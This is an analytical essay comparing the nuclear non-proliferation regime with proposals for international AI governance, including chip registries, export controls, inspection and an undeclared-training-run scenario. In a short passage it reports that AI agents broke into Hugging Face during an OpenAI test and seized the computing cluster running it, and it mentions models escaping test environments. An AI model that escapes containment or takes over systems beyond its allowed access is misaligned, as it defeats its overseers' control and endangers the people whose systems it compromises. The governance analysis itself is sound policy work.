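### Belfield's four institutions

The plan that does use this link is in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It covers only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run them. Belfield assumes that better systems will keep needing much more compute, which only a few companies can afford, and accepts that the plan makes much less sense otherwise.

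The first layer is national law. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) would have to tell its government. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting. It would protect the trained model from theft, report its large data centres and let independent testers examine the model before release. To catch undeclared runs, an auditor could send a coded challenge to a random chip in a data centre. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with something else, without revealing what it was computing.

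This layer has weakened since Belfield wrote. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American order that set the 10²⁶ threshold. The EU's AI law uses 10²⁵, a tenth of the figure Belfield treats as a common standard.

#### The agency

An International AI Agency would harmonize these national rules and check that governments enforced them. In Belfield's proposal, it would set safeguards standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and share its benefits. Its mandate would copy Article II of the IAEA Statute almost word for word, replacing atomic energy with frontier AI.

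The agency would grow out of existing cooperation in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through an international network.
3. Governments turn the results into common standards at AI summits.
4. Monitors compare what companies have published and promised with what national institutes find, and try out remote checks on chips.
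5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to see whether anyone has tampered with randomly chosen chips.

Belfield does not expect inspections soon, and points out that the IAEA agreed on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. The larger difference from the IAEA is membership. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to chip controls and the fear of espionage. By contrast, the Soviet Union sat on the IAEA's Board from the beginning.

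#### The chips

The Secure Chips Agreement is Belfield's "NPT for AI". Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could ask the members to reconsider.

Belfield compares this rule to Article III of the NPT, but it is closer to the NSG's stricter condition of full-scope safeguards, because it applies to the buyer's whole programme rather than the goods sold. The Secure Chips Agreement would therefore combine the work of two nuclear arrangements, a treaty that sets the terms and a suppliers' club that applies them.

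Belfield gives three reasons why the threat of refusal would work:

- New chips overtake old ones within a few years or even months, so a buyer cannot stockpile them and must keep coming back.
- Each dual-use item on the NSG's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.
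- The rule would leave most trade alone, because the chips in question make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

The agreement would also start small. Exporters would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, suppliers would keep a chain of custody, so that if a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would check a random sample. Later chips would have security features, such as a limit on how many can work together, or a requirement for regular signed permission, without which the chip would slow down or stop. Only in the last phase would members withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

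One of these features would reveal where a chip is. A computer sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the computer is next to the data centre where the chip should be, a chip 7,000 kilometres away would answer about 70 milliseconds late. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Belfield puts the delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, which is far too low and makes the method look harder than it is.

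Belfield expects three objections. The agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to make chips at home, although export controls already do that. It would divide countries into haves and have-nots, as the NPT does, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. It would also antagonise China. Belfield replies to the last objection that existing controls cut China off, while the agreement would let it regain access to chips through verified compliance. But a state could buy chips only if it took part in the agency, and Belfield expects the agency to leave China out. China, the main target of the controls, could therefore regain access only if it were allowed to join or the agency agreed to certify outsiders.

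#### The joint project

Belfield's fourth institution would build frontier AI itself. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool money for very large computing clusters, as several countries did to develop the F-35 fighter. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American government would make most decisions after consulting the others. The partners would start with a pilot and decide every year or two whether to pay for the next generation. If the project went well, chipmakers would sell it the best chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else.

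Belfield ranks this project against private companies and a purely national programme on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the criteria are hard to measure.

Nothing in today's nuclear regime corresponds to this project. The closest precedent is the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have included the Soviet Union. Belfield would exclude rivals because they might steal the technology, but suggests sharing some test results and notices of training runs to reassure them. Belfield only briefly mentions a separate agreement between rivals, a "new START for AI".

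#### What joins the parts

Suppose a country outside the original group wants 100,000 advanced chips for a new data centre. It first passes a law that requires companies to report large training runs and admit testers. The International AI Agency reviews the law and its enforcement, and finds the country compliant. The exporting governments then license the sale, and the registry records where each chip goes. If the agency later withdraws its finding, the exporters stop selling, but the chips already delivered would keep working unless the exporters had built in a need for regular permission to run.

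Belfield's plan relies on this link more heavily than nuclear suppliers do, since refusing chips is also the plan's main penalty and it has no equivalent of referral to the Security Council. It leaves much unspecified about how the agency would decide that a state no longer complies, including who would vote and how large a majority they would need. The IAEA's history suggests that these rules would be among the hardest to negotiate.

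Belfield's agency would inspect companies and their data centres. Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter version in 2023, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries, as the civil aviation body does when it audits national aviation regulators. Each country would inspect its own companies, so industrial secrets would stay at home. Other countries would raise trade barriers against uncertified countries and against products whose supply chains used AI from those countries. Belfield would cut off what a country needs to make AI, whereas Trager and colleagues would make it harder to sell the results. Belfield sees the difference between inspecting companies and certifying countries as one of degree.

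### Four bodies divided along other lines

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues first identified the work to be done, then looked for institutions to do it. The eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. One of them, Duncan Snidal, had helped develop the theory that states deliberately design their institutions to suit the problem.

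They listed eight functions. Four concern research and technology: safety research, agreement on risks and benefits, the development of frontier AI, and access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped the functions into four possible bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
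- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would take all four functions concerned with rules, although the authors are unsure how far it should monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and make them available to countries that would otherwise go without. The authors compare it to the vaccine alliance Gavi and to the IAEA's fuel bank.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together with the computing power and models they need, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

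This division differs from the nuclear one in an important way. The IAEA inspects and the NSG controls trade, but the Governance Organization would do both. Ho and colleagues also separate making rules from producing and sharing technology, whereas the IAEA combines inspection with technical help.

The four bodies are also more loosely linked than those in Belfield's plan. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might have to accept the Governance Organization's rules before they could use the Collaborative's systems or obtain enough computing power, and that states could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, as they refuse flights from countries that fail aviation audits. They present these as possible incentives, and none of the four bodies depends on them.

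The Commission would have little research to assess and might become politicized. The Governance Organization might set standards too slowly for the technology. The Collaborative could hardly spread powerful systems without also spreading dangerous abilities. The Safety Project would need companies to share their most valuable models, and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

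The paper allows for fewer than four bodies. It suggests that the Commission and the Safety Project would fit together naturally, and that the Collaborative could also take over the safety research. It does not claim that its grouping is the most promising one. The paper is more useful as a list of jobs that somebody would have to do than as an argument for dividing them in a particular way.

### A club with conditions

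Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, classify governance by who enforces the rules (private groups, states or international bodies) and at what stage of a technology (development, spread or use), which gives nine combinations. The IAEA is their example of an international body monitoring development, and the NPT is their example of states limiting spread. The nuclear regime thus covers at least two of the nine combinations, and a proposal modelled only on the IAEA would leave out the states' role in limiting spread.

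The option they call NPT+ has three parts:

1. A few states have the technology, and they use export controls, agreements or both to keep others from developing it.
2. The states that have it agree on how they may use it, by treaty or informal norm.
3. The states that go without receive economic benefits. They might also use advanced systems through an interface that accepts requests but never hands over a copy of the model.

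The third part does for AI what Article IV does for nuclear energy. But NPT+ mainly divides states by membership and leaves most enforcement to governments. It would need less intrusive inspection than a cap on AI development, because the great powers inside the club could keep building what they liked. Emery‑Xu and colleagues accept an informal arrangement as one way to limit spread, citing the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states exchange information about exports of weapons and related goods.

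NPT+ also differs from Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement on this point. The agreement would in principle let any state earn access by passing the agency's checks, whereas NPT+, like the NPT, would give states that follow the rules a share of the benefits without admitting them to the privileged group.

The case for NPT+ is mostly historical. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that it is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong precedent. They find no clear example of great powers limiting the development of such a technology when they had no ready substitute for it. The great powers did agree in 1972 to give up biological weapons, but they still had nuclear ones. If Emery‑Xu and colleagues are right and AI has no substitute, a treaty limiting the great powers' own development of it would probably be very hard to reach.

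Even so, they do not recommend NPT+ outright. They also consider worldwide monitoring of AI development, an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946, and dominance by a single actor that pulls far ahead. They conclude it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verification or an international monopoly is most feasible, though a non-proliferation regime may be a necessary foundation.

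### What governments have already built

Export control is the most developed part. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and Japan and the Netherlands later restricted equipment too. Belfield expected these controls to continue because both American parties supported them.

American export policy has been less steady than that. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen close partners buy chips almost freely, barred sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped sales to most others. No government has come closer to the Secure Chips Agreement, but the United States sorted the countries itself, without an international agency. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip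 to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. Selling chips on those terms does not reward countries for regulating AI.

National institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere test frontier models and compare methods through an international network. Most of these institutes work by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a release. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss AI governance. In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks.

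| Nuclear function | Nuclear body | Proposed AI body | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared activity | IAEA | International AI Agency (Belfield); Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | No inspectorate; national institutes test some models |
| Limiting who has the technology | NPT | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield); NPT+ (Emery‑Xu and colleagues) | No treaty |
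| Controlling trade | NSG | Secure Chips Agreement; Governance Organization | American, Japanese and Dutch export controls |
| Detecting secret activity worldwide | CTBTO | No separate body; Belfield relies on the agency, national auditors and a chip registry | None |
| Reviewing progress | NPT review conference | No separate body; Belfield relies on AI summits | AI summits since 2023; UN Global Dialogue |
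| Assessing the science | UN committee, on radiation only | Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | UN scientific panel |
| Sharing benefits | IAEA | International AI Agency; Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | No comparable body |
| Developing the technology jointly | None since the plan of 1946 failed | US-led allied project (Belfield) | None |
| Penalising a breach | UN Security Council | Refusal of chips by exporters (Belfield) | No agreed penalty |
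| Agreements between rivals | US-Russian treaties, now expired | "New START for AI" (mentioned by Belfield) | US-China channel and talks |

Governments are building these parts of AI governance in a different order from the nuclear ones. The IAEA had inspectors before nuclear suppliers agreed on any export list, but with AI the export controls have come first. An official licensing centrifuge parts can check whether the buyer has an agreement with the IAEA. An official licensing AI chips has no such agency to consult and must rely on the exporting government's view of the buyer.

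## Where does the nuclear division fail to fit AI?

Of the four nuclear functions, export control suits AI best, because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspection suits it only partly, since inspectors could count chips but not copies of a model. Test monitoring hardly transfers, and a review conference for AI would require governments to agree first on who may have the technology. Giving each function to a separate body would also be harder, because several functions depend on the same records of chips and models.

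### Copies do not show in the accounts

The IAEA's accounts can show that nuclear material has gone missing, because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place.

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, set during training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit office connection could send it abroad in about four and a half hours. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the kind of accounting used to detect missing nuclear material would not show that anything was stolen.

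The copy would also be hard to find later. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that bomb materials have unique signatures, so inspectors can detect secret work from tiny traces. Customs officers can also detect radiation at a border, but chips and drives full of weights don't give off any.

Many developers publish their models' weights so that others can download and adapt the models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than two million models by 2025. Gomes also describes an experiment in which further training on ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safeguards. Inspection could therefore help only before a developer releases the weights.

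The usual reply is to count chips. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but argues that training is not, because it takes expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. Chips are in some ways easier to count than plutonium, because each is a separate object that can carry its own number, whereas the amount of plutonium inside a pipe has to be estimated.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how such a count might work. Each state would report the locations, specifications and identifiers of its most advanced AI chips to an international organisation. It would also report the machines that make them. It would keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, except for a limited time in transit. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips anywhere else.

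Belfield compares training a model with enriching uranium. If that comparison holds, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because training does not use them up. Counting chips would therefore be like counting centrifuges, which inspectors have tried only in Iran, under the 2015 deal. Inspectors who miss a hidden centrifuge plant may still find the uranium, but those who miss a hidden data centre would have no material to measure.

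Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible AI versions. One AI version is a confidential report listing every chip, server, memory unit and cooling system in a data centre, modelled on the inventory that nuclear plants submit. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because only a central body with the power to demand such reports could run it.

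### How many chips make a significant quantity?

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly what a state needs for one bomb. For an AI counterpart, suppose that governments worry about any training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Belfield's plan, and that a cheat wants to finish one in 90 days.

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cheat needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
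2. Assume a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 32,000 chips.

A cheat who could spend a year on the training run would need fewer chips, about 8,000, whereas taking longer does not reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb. The chips could also be reused for another run.

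The larger problem is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Nobody knows how fast this will continue, so the table assumes two rates, a threefold and a sixfold improvement each year. It leaves out gains from faster chips.

| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold yearly gain | Chips needed, sixfold yearly gain | Plutonium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 8 kg |
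| 1 | 11,000 | 5,400 | 8 kg |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 | 8 kg |

The plutonium figure stays the same from year to year, but an inspectorate that set its threshold at 32,000 chips would have to keep lowering it, and would soon be looking for groups of chips small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

Smugglers have already moved chips on that scale. Gomes cites a network the US Justice Department broke up, which smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, about a sixth of what a 10²⁶ run would take in the first row of the table, but nearly all of what it would take a year later at the faster rate.

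Defenders of chip counting can reply that the threshold should move as well. Belfield expects it to rise over time, so that it catches only the few largest training runs. Whether that is safe depends on what governments fear. If they want to know who leads the field, the threshold should rise, because last year's result matters less once rivals have passed it. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a dangerous virus, the threshold has to fall as better algorithms let smaller runs produce that ability, because the virus is just as dangerous when better models exist. A rising threshold keeps inspection costs down by excluding those smaller runs, so it doesn't address this second danger.

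Declared data centres may be a bigger worry than hidden ones. A company with a million chips in a declared data centre could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, if the work divided perfectly among the chips. The IAEA tries to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, but a three-day run could start and finish between monthly visits. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

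*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let chips go on running existing services, but would require their owner to switch them off if the treaty's technical body could not be sure that they were being used only for permitted work. Inspectors or an approved device would confirm that they stayed off. The draft cites as a precedent the IAEA's seals, more than 23,000 of which are in place at nuclear sites. But sealing a cask of plutonium costs its owner little, whereas switching off a data centre's chips stops it from earning money.

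### No explosion to listen for

Test-ban monitors don't need the help of the country they are watching, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground on other continents. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the test ban's monitoring network as "entirely remote". Training an AI model doesn't produce seismic waves that monitors could detect from abroad.

The draft treaty suggests that monitors outside a data centre could learn something from its power use, heat and network traffic. This would help if they were already watching the right building, but power use would not easily identify it. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling, 32,000 chips would draw about 45 megawatts, which is noticeable but no more than plenty of factories use. The 5,400 chips in the table would draw under 8 megawatts. The readings also would not easily show whether the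 chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Monitors could detect AI training much more easily at the frontier. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs may need five gigawatts, the output of the biggest nuclear power stations. Nobody could hide such a site from satellites, and the leading developers mostly announce their data centres anyway. Monitors would struggle to find somebody repeating that work two years later with far fewer chips.

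AI monitors also have no clear event to look for. The test ban outlaws a single act that lasts a fraction of a second. An AI system can do harm once it is public, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two nuclear analysts who see no equivalent in nuclear weapons to releasing a system to everybody. A system can also do harm before release, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally.

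Hugging Face is an example of how this can happen. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the site during one of OpenAI's tests. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says the agents also took over the computer cluster running the test.

Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the attack unfolded almost exactly as an attempted AI takeover would. This is disputable, but the attack does undermine any plan that doesn't check a model until its developer releases it.

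The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre might be a closer nuclear model than the CTBTO. It passes on information in a crisis, relying on reports rather than sensors, and Wasil suggests AI governance could imitate it. Krawec offers another substitute, a public database of model releases, patents, research papers and shipments of computing hardware, and rates it among the strongest candidates for short-term adoption. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent, much as seismologists pooled their records before there was a test-ban treaty. It would inevitably be incomplete, because developers can choose not to publish what they want to hide.

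### Few suppliers, for now

Suppliers are more concentrated in AI than in nuclear technology, which gives AI governance an advantage. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, while Belfield reports 6 to 59 suppliers for each dual-use nuclear item. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

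This matters because a country can get around an export ban if any supplier is willing to sell to it. In the 1970s, Pakistan's buyers could go from one European workshop to the next, and Pakistan could eventually make what it failed to buy. A country that ASML is barred from supplying cannot buy the same machine from another maker. Nuclear export controls depend on 48 governments cooperating, whereas five could control most of the AI supply chain. Belfield adds that this chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that rivals have failed to break into it despite the high profits.

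*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but the article argues that chips do not. Smugglers already get them into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make them, and slightly less advanced know-how is spreading quickly. On this view, export controls can delay the technology's spread, and governments should decide how to use that time rather than expect to contain the technology.

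Buyers can also get round the controls by using older chips in larger numbers. The 10²⁶ run would take about 129,000 chips a quarter as fast, which is expensive and wasteful but possible. Iraq made a similar choice when it enriched uranium by a method that the Americans had abandoned. Or buyers can rent chips in somebody else's data centre and download the finished weights, so no chip crosses a border. A country that pays for enrichment abroad, by contrast, still has to ship the uranium home, where inspectors can count it.

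A customer may also need fewer of the best chips than the designers of the controls assumed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite American export restrictions, and claimed that it rivaled leading American systems at a much lower cost. Gomes treats this as evidence that export controls alone cannot stop highly capable models from appearing.

In 2024, Belfield thought that chip smuggling was minor and that a Chinese supply chain was years or decades away. The later smuggling case makes his view of smuggling look optimistic, though even 5,000 chips are few compared with the tens of millions he expects a leading training run to need by 2030. His estimate for the supply chain matters more and is harder to test. If it is right, suppliers have more control over AI than they ever had over centrifuges. Otherwise, they will lose most of that control at about the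 time a new agency is ready to use it.

Export control also doesn't cover what suppliers do at home. Gomes cites data showing that the United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips and China about 15%. Limits on American chip exports don't restrict how American companies use the chips they keep.

### Who would be allowed to have it?

Parties to the NPT can review how they are carrying it out because the treaty specifies each party's obligations. It divides states by whether they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those explosions were public, so states know which group they are in, whatever they think of the division.

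AI has no comparable event. Governments could name the countries whose companies had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by a certain date, but companies do not always disclose how much computing they used, and better algorithms would soon let others get the same result with less. A deeper reason, according to AI Frontiers, is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even one old bomb changes how others treat it. The advantage from AI depends on how good a system is, so an old one is worth little. The article accepts that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might create a sharp divide, but describes the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

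Even if a workable line existed, the leading states would have to want one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what stability between them would mean. They also warn that rivals will consider a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead, which was the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan.

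A review meeting for AI arguably does not need two classes of member. States could report on how they regulate their own companies and question one another about it, as they already do to some extent at AI summits. That would be useful, but it would give nobody a treaty right to complain, whereas states without nuclear weapons can accuse the nuclear powers of breaking Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

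Private ownership of AI is another difficulty, because company heads would have no seat at a conference of governments. Gibbons observes that the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release powerful models, and compares their position with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

But private companies also own many nuclear reactors, and the IAEA inspects them without trouble because the state signs the agreement and makes its companies comply. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* adds a precedent for companies cooperating on safety. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged the reputation of every American nuclear company, and public support for nuclear energy was 46% that year, down from 69% in 1977. In December 1979 the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to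 improve one another's safety.

Governments understood nuclear technology before companies did, because they built the first reactors and bombs and then licensed companies to use part of the technology. AI companies developed the most capable models themselves, so a government that wants to regulate those models has to learn about them from the companies. The American institute also worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and most governments have no such power over AI models.

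### Do the functions separate?

Nuclear functions are fairly easy to divide because each depends mainly on its own kind of evidence. The seismic record of an explosion does not help a customs officer judge an order for valves, and a licensing office can apply its list of controlled goods without seeing any plant's uranium accounts. Sharing more evidence would help, but each body can do most of its work alone.

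With AI, inspecting data centres, evaluating models and controlling trade in chips all draw on the same records.

| Record | Use in inspection | Use in evaluating models | Use in trade control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each chip is and who owns it | Finding chips that have left declared sites | Estimating whether somebody could have trained an undeclared model | Checking that a buyer has not resold its chips |
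| How much computing each training run used | Checking that the owner declared the run | Deciding which models need testing | Judging whether an order fits its stated purpose |
| What the finished model can do | Deciding whether the threshold is still in the right place | Setting conditions for its release | Deciding which chips are powerful enough to control |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors visit chip factories to find out how many chips they make and of what kind, and visit data centres to check the chips and the records of large training runs. An inspector checking whether any chips were missing and an export official who wanted to know how many there were to sell would both start from the factory count.

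There is still a case for keeping some of the work separate. Counting chips requires only serial numbers and locations, while evaluating a model may reveal how to make it help with a biological weapon and may require access to weights worth billions of dollars. A body that held all of this would be an obvious target for spies. The IAEA faces a milder version of the same problem with warheads, which is why its experts worked on machines that give only a yes-or-no result.

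Chip counting and trade control are therefore poorly suited to separate bodies unless both bodies can read the same register. A separate body could more easily test models, provided that it learned how much computing went into each model and shared its findings with the others.

In *Going Nuclear?* (2023), Backovsky and Bryson argue for a centralised AI agency. They think the IAEA succeeds because it combines political authority with technical skill, and because its staff are independent enough to contradict a great power, as the director general did over Iraq in 2003. This is a good argument for giving inspectors a governing board and a strong laboratory. But it does not settle how many functions to merge, because the IAEA has these strengths even though other bodies handle trade control and test monitoring.

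Panda suggests dividing the work differently. The IAEA checks inside a state that a civil programme stays civil, while arms control treaties let states check one another, using methods that range from missile base inspections to the test ban's distant sensors. Panda complains that AI writers don't keep the two separate. This distinction may matter more for AI than the one between inspection and trade, because about nine tenths of the computing capacity is in the United States and China. An agency like the IAEA could check most other countries, but these two would probably want to check each other.

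### The argument over the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but the comparison also has many critics. In a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Panda and Christopher LaRoche argue that the analogy credits nuclear governance with successes that experts still dispute. They also point out that the bombing of Japan turned fear into political action, and that nothing comparable has happened with AI. The recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments alarmed officials, but they did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives.

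AI Frontiers argues that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical work through bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the international organisations for aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis also favour the FDA's approach of staged launches, audits and risk assessments, and would model any international agency on the climate panel. They wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban would be technically almost impossible.

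The critics are right that most AI is an ordinary commercial product, and treating every use of it like plutonium would be absurd. But under their alternatives, a body that approves finished products would act too late to prevent harm during development. The FDA avoids this problem with medicines by also controlling trials on people, and an AI regulator would need similar power over training and testing. It would then have to find out who was training what, which would again require tracking chips and carrying out inspections.

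Backovsky and Bryson defend the analogy by arguing that all computing takes space, time and energy, and that the data centres behind AI need guarding much as power stations do. They also argue that governments should set up an AI agency before agreeing on a treaty for it to enforce, because the IAEA had more than a decade to train inspectors and earn trust before the NPT gave it its main job. The nuclear record does support this head start, but the argument assumes that the agency's methods will still be useful when the treaty arrives. Uranium accounting stayed useful because uranium did not change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that AI's faster pace leaves less time to build institutions than the nuclear regime had.

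Hatz defends the comparison more modestly, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives people words for strategic problems, makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI. These are persuasive reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't support copying any particular institution.

Belfield and the critics disagree mainly about how long a handful of companies will control the best chips. The critics accept that these companies control them today, and Belfield agrees that chip controls would matter much less if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Panda adds that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and is likely to be for AI too. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche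 and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The IAEA's system depends on domestic governance coming first, because its accounts begin with what each government requires its plants to report.

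## What would the nuclear regime's faults do to a divided AI regime?

The IAEA learns about most nuclear plants from the governments that host them, and an AI agency would learn about most training runs the same way. A government that does not report a training run is therefore a good test of Belfield's institutions, which divide the work among national regulators, an International AI Agency, the chip-exporting governments and an allied development project.

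### An undeclared training run

Suppose a country joined the agency and so qualified to buy 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $3 billion at $30,000 each. The chips are in a data centre that the agency knows about. A company there starts a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes 87 days if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run is three times the size at which Belfield would require the company to notify its government, and the company does so. Belfield also expects national institutes to tell one another when a company plans to start training, but the country's institute stays silent because the government wants the model for its intelligence service.

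The chip registry would show nothing wrong, because every chip is where its owner said it would be. The data centre's usage reports would go first to the host's auditors, who answer to the government that is hiding the run. Belfield's remote check could show that the chips are busy but not what they are computing, and busy chips are normal in a commercial data centre. IAEA inspectors in Iraq similarly checked the declared material but missed a secret programme nearby. An employee or a foreign intelligence service would probably notice first, much as an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden plants. In this scenario, another member government tips off the agency on day 40.

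The agency may then find that it has no right to see the records of the run. The inspectors Belfield describes might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering, and in this case nobody has tampered with any. To see the records, inspectors would need something like the IAEA's special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993.

Inspections might also never begin. If all five main chip-supplying countries had to ratify the founding treaty, it could stall as the test-ban treaty has. That treaty's organisation can record explosions but cannot inspect a site. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, is one of the five. It is not a UN member and few governments recognise it as a state, so it probably could not join on ordinary terms.

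Belfield leaves open who would decide that the host had broken the rules if inspectors got in and found the run. If the agency's members decided by consensus, the host could veto the finding against itself, just as any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block that group's decisions. A majority vote would remove the veto, but the likely members are American allies and may be reluctant to condemn one of their own. In 2004 the IAEA's Board expressed concern about South Korea's secret enrichment but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

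Belfield's plan has no Security Council, so no permanent member could block the case after the agency's finding. But each exporting government would still decide for itself whether to stop deliveries, and some would favor an ally with a $3 billion order. Nuclear suppliers waived their strictest condition for India in 2008, and China sold reactors to Pakistan without asking for a waiver. A similar exemption would do more harm under Belfield's plan, because its main penalty is refusing chips.

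Stopping deliveries would also leave the host with the 100,000 chips it already has, unless those chips needed signed permission to run, as Belfield suggests. Exporters could then disable them by not issuing permission, much as sanctions on Iran returned under snapback unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Belfield also describes multiparty control, in which a large run cannot begin until every designated party has approved it cryptographically. This would have stopped the host on day one, but it would also let any party veto lawful runs. A government could use that veto in a dispute about something else, as governments have done at NPT review conferences.

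Suppose the host says the company ran several separate experiments, each below the threshold. Somebody has to decide whether to add them together. Belfield's provision for reassessing a country that returns to compliance does not help one that denies having broken the rules. The Iran deal's Joint Commission could settle some such disputes, but it stopped meeting and nobody replaced it. An AI appeals panel with a fixed term could disappear in the same way, or a single government could end it, as Russia did with the UN panel on North Korean sanctions.

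### How quickly would the bodies have to act?

Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, each taking months to train. The table applies the nuclear response times to the host's case and starts the shorter procedures on day 40, when the tip arrived.

| Nuclear procedure | Time it took or allowed | Result at the same speed in the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Iran deal: ruling on access to a site | Up to 24 days from a formal request | Access by day 64, with 23 days of training left |
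| Iran deal: snapback, from notice to sanctions | 30 days | Penalty on day 70, with 17 days left |
| Iran deal: full route from access request to sanctions | Up to 89 days without extensions | Penalty by day 129, six weeks after the run ends |
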